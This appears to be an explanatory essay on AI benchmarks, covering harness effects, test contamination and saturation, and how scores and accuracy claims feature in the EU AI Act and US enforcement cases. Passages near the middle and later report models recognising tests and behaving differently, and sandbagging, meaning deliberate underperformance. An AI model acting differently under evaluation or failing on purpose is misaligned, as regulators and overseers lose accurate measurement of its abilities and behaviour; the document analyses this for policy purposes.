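For a multiple-choice test, software puts each question to the model, compares the reply with a stored answer and reports the percentage that match. Open-ended work is harder to mark. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, uses faults that people had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Software then runs checks that the model has not seen, some to test whether the fault is gone and others to test whether anything else has broken. The model gets credit only if every check passes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and published the 500 they judged sound as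 SWE-bench Verified.

The tester makes several choices that can change the result. The first is the prompt, the instructions given with each task. It may ask for only an answer or for the full working, and it may include solved examples.

A score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. A model that solves a task three times in ten will get credit for it 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵) if the tester allows five attempts and counts any success. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, for a score of 13 per cent. In a second run it also solved six, but not all the same ones. Counting a problem as solved if either run got it right raised the score to 17 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

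In those runs the model could search the web and execute code. Epoch, which runs the benchmark, considers searching fair because the problems are secret and looking up papers is a normal part of mathematics. A greater concern is that OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, has 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch keeps the other 20 to itself. GPT-5 Pro solved five of those 20 and three of the 28 that OpenAI has, so there is no sign that OpenAI's access helped, though the numbers are small.

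Every test of this kind needs a harness, the software that passes tasks to the model, stores its notes and runs its commands. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch substantially upgraded its harness for that test in February 2026 and uses only 484 of the 500 tasks. Epoch's results from before and after the upgrade are therefore not strictly comparable with each other, or with those of a company that ran all 500.

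### One model, two scores

A harness can have an enormous effect on a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. A model's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, the non-profit ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

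ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model under two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and in it the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The reasoning effort in the table is a setting for how much the model reasons before acting.

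| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | OpenAI's features | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

At the same "high" setting, GPT-6 Astra scored either 54.8 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness. OpenAI advertises the 99.9 on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Under the standard harness, the score also varied greatly with the computing budget, with the cheapest run scoring highest and the most expensive among the lowest.

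OpenAI's customers can use features that OpenAI built for them, so 99.9 per cent may be closer to what they get. The higher figure is therefore not the AI equivalent of gross horsepower, which measured the output of a bare engine that no driver ever got. The standard harness is better for comparing companies. The disagreement over soundbars and the Amplifier Rule was similar, since a uniform test made products comparable but did not suit all of them. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. If a law referred to "the ARC-AGI-3 score" without naming the harness, a developer could choose between two scores 45 points apart at that setting.

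### How quickly tests wear out

When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. OpenAI's comparison, as the software company Vellum reproduces it, lists two of Anthropic's Fable models at 87.8 per cent and its Opus 5 at 73.2. The tier was revised between the 2025 and 2026 tests, so the scores do not come from exactly the same problems. All the 2026 scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41, which suggests that the revised tier has 41 problems and that Astra missed one.

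SWE-bench Verified lasted slightly longer, from August 2024 to February 2026, but it failed in a different way. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting the score. The best result had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

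They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49, the checks required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of checks, for instance, required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a repair that used any other name failed. In another 26, the checks covered work that the description left out. The remaining seven had other defects.

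Those 82 tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best models were already within three points of that. OpenAI described the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so the actual limit may be a little higher.

The other problem was that models had been trained on some of the answers. The Python projects are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only its identification number. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written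 reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden checks required but the description did not, and placed it in roughly the right version of the software.

OpenAI sells models that compete on these scores, but it was abandoning its own benchmark, and Epoch now also labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of the same leakage.

If a law of mid-2025 had placed extra duties on any model scoring above 50 per cent on FrontierMath's Tier 4, it would at first have covered no models, and 14 months later it would have covered all four in OpenAI's comparison. Passing that threshold would still have shown that a model could do difficult mathematics, but it would no longer have distinguished the leading model from the others. The American limit on computer exports would likewise have stopped distinguishing the most powerful computers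 if officials had left it at 2,000 MTOPS.

A law that used SWE-bench Verified would have a worse problem. A model probably could not score above 85 per cent unless it had learned some of the hidden requirements during training, so a threshold set there would detect exposure to the test more than programming ability. A developer could stay below the threshold by removing the benchmark's 12 projects from its training data, and the model would be about as useful as before.

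Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay by Urs Gasser and two co-authors in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports direct evidence of this, and evidence that models can sometimes work out what a test is for. It compares the risk to Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, though nobody has to program a model to behave differently during a test. The essay also claims that models adapt during an evaluation, which is misleading as a general description. A finished model's weights do not normally change during a test. The adaptation happens later, when developers use the results to decide what to train next.

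A model's ability to recognise tests probably distorts tests of behaviour more than tests of skill. A model that recognises a test can refuse a dangerous request it would otherwise have granted, but it cannot fake the ability to solve a mathematics problem. It can deliberately fail to solve one, though, which matters if a high score brings legal duties.

### Where scores and accuracy figures have legal force

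Under Article 51(1) and Annex XIII of the AI Act, EU officials may use benchmarks to judge whether a model is capable enough to be treated as a systemic risk, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* Exceeding the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption that it is. The Act does not name a test or set a minimum score. A developer that contests the classification has a reason to want low scores, but if it has advertised its model as the best in the world, it would find it hard to argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

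The other provision, Article 15, applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The maker must state the system's level of accuracy, and the metric it used, in the instructions for use, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. This duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Six days before the first date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay for stand-alone systems is 16 months, and scores on Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark rose from about 5 per cent to saturation in less time than that.

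Article 15 leaves the choice of metric open, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and 20 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everybody classifies 980 people correctly, so its accuracy is 98 per cent. A second program finds 15 of the 20 suitable applicants and wrongly passes 45 others. It classifies 950 people correctly, so its accuracy is 95 per cent, although it is the only one an employer could use. Ranking the programs by the share of suitable applicants they find would put the second first, with 75 per cent against 0.

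The Act's drafters saw some of this difficulty, and the Act requires the Commission to work with measurement authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Recital 74, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, says that makers should avoid misleading statements and refers to the EU's laws on legal metrology, which cover instruments such as shop scales. An inspector can check a scale with a standard weight, but there is no equivalent standard for checking an AI system that assesses job applicants, because whether someone was suitable for a job is itself a matter of judgement.

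Until agreed methods exist, makers will be in much the same position as audio companies under the FTC's original Amplifier Rule, which let them choose important test conditions if they disclosed their choices. But an employer or hospital buying a high-risk system can ask its own experts to interpret the figure, or demand a trial, which few stereo buyers would do.

The thresholds in the American laws and bills compared earlier are based on compute, revenue and spending. None is based on a benchmark score, a hallucination rate (how often a model makes something up) or the length of task a model can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. Unlike compute, a score is unknown before training starts, and it is easier to make artificially low. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can make a model underperform on chosen tests, a practice called sandbagging.

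### Workado and Pieces Technologies

Authorities can challenge false accuracy figures under ordinary rules against deceptive advertising, without a special AI law. Workado, an American company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-generated text as over 98 per cent accurate across all types of such text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, the tool was right about 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, according to the agency's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025).

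That is a real-world gap of 46 per cent for those customers. Depending on the texts chosen, a test could have produced almost any figure between 53 and 98 per cent. If the tool did reach 98 per cent on academic work, a test made up of nine-tenths academic texts would have given 93.5 per cent, and a test with one-tenth would have given 57.5. The 53 per cent covers only texts that an AI had written. A tool that called everything AI-generated would score 100 per cent on that measure but mislabel every human-written text, so a buyer needs to know the error rates for both kinds of text.

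The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz gives the date as 28 August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence and email its customers about the settlement. The order does not prescribe a test or a minimum accuracy, so the company could lawfully advertise 53 per cent accuracy, or 98 per cent on academic texts if it could prove that figure.

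The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, had brought a case about hallucinations a year earlier against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records and drafted clinical notes for several Texas hospitals. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement in September 2024.

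Texas published no measured rate to compare with the claim, so nobody outside the dispute can tell whether it was wrong or by how much. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, that it stood by its rate. The agreement involved no payment and lasts five years, though the attorney general may end it after one year if the company asks.

A rate that low is very hard to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 notes, a tester would have to check about 300,000 notes and find none. The unit also matters. If the rate were per statement, and a note contained 50 statements, one error in 100,000 statements would mean one in every 2,000 notes. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor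 substantiate them, which is a sensible way to deal with this.

Neither case made a particular benchmark part of the law, so sellers have no official test to train their models for. But this kind of enforcement is slow, targets one company at a time, and comes after customers have paid. It also requires an agency willing to test the product, as one did with Workado's.

### Rankings, standards and expiry dates

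The broadest criticism of benchmarks comes from inside the European Commission, whose officials will have to use them. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at its research centre, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the faults into nine groups. One group covers poor records of who made a dataset and how. Research they cite found that more than 70 per cent of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers were borrowed from a different field. They also describe tests that do not measure what their names suggest, companies that tune models to the test, and safety benchmarks on which models score better just because they are more capable, so that general progress looks like progress on safety.

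The review covers only publications mainly about the faults of benchmarks and leaves out those that merely applied or proposed one. It is therefore a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't show how often these faults occur.

In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, defends benchmarks for the narrower purpose of ranking models. Koyejo's main evidence is a 2019 experiment by Benjamin Recht and colleagues on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Researchers had been competing on the same test images for years, so Recht's team collected new ones in the same way. Every model scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, so the old scores were a reliable guide to which models were better but not to how accurate each one was.

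A researcher comparing a new method with an old one needs only their ranking, and if it is misleading, the team loses some weeks of work. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe to release needs to know its absolute level of performance, and other people get hurt when that figure is wrong. Koyejo adds that a company can try a product on its own staff before deciding, whereas a regulator often has to decide on evidence supplied beforehand.

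Koyejo accepts that the ranking may also break down when some developers train for a test more than others do, or when every model scores near the top. Gross horsepower could misrank cars as well, and it put the Cadillac Eldorado above a Corvette that was more powerful in ordinary use. Still, the distinction between rank and level is useful for reading the AI Act. When a developer argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission mainly needs to know where the model ranks, but an accuracy figure in a hiring program's instructions has to be correct in itself.

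Amina Abdu and Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan are more worried about who writes the tests. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026), they observe that companies describe their own evaluations in the language of technical standards. Bodies such as ISO develop a standard through a formal process in which experts and affected groups reach agreement, and an evaluation then checks whether a product meets it. In AI the evaluation comes first and often replaces the standard, so a company that sells a model also decides what counts as safe. Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to have the standard written first, with the involvement of the public and specialists in the harm concerned.

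They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing was in its infancy compared with the testing of aircraft and cars, and asked for money to improve it. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation. AI testing is also less mature, and anyone who wants standards to come first has to accept some delay while experts agree on them.

Earlier cases only partly support Abdu and Jacobs. Nebraska tested tractors before the industry had a common test, and did it well. Carmakers' engineers wrote the standard for net horsepower, and its worst weakness was that for decades no outsider had to watch the measurement. Independent testing may therefore matter as much as whether the industry has a common test first. ARC Prize and Epoch already do some independent testing of AI, although Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark was funded by a company whose models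 Epoch tests.

Gasser and his co-authors accept that every test will decay and want the law to plan for it. They propose a sunset clause for each major evaluation framework, so that it lapses unless someone confirms that it still works. A standing body would watch for signs of decay, such as scores suddenly jumping to the top of the scale, leading models getting similar scores, test items appearing in training data, or scores rising without better results in actual use. They also want several measures at once, each covering one aspect, with no overall grade. For a hiring system, these might be how often it picks suitable people, whether it selects different groups at similar rates, and whether it performs as well on applicants from a different year.

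Using several measures would have exposed the useless hiring program in the earlier example. But a developer could not be sure what to do when the measures disagreed, and a single number is attractive because it avoids that uncertainty. A fixed expiry date is also hard to choose. Three years would be short for a law, yet FrontierMath's Tier 4 and SWE-bench Verified both stopped being useful tests in half that time. A review triggered by the warning signs would have caught the problem sooner. The law would also have to settle which rule applies after one test ends and before the next is approved, when a developer may be halfway through training a model.
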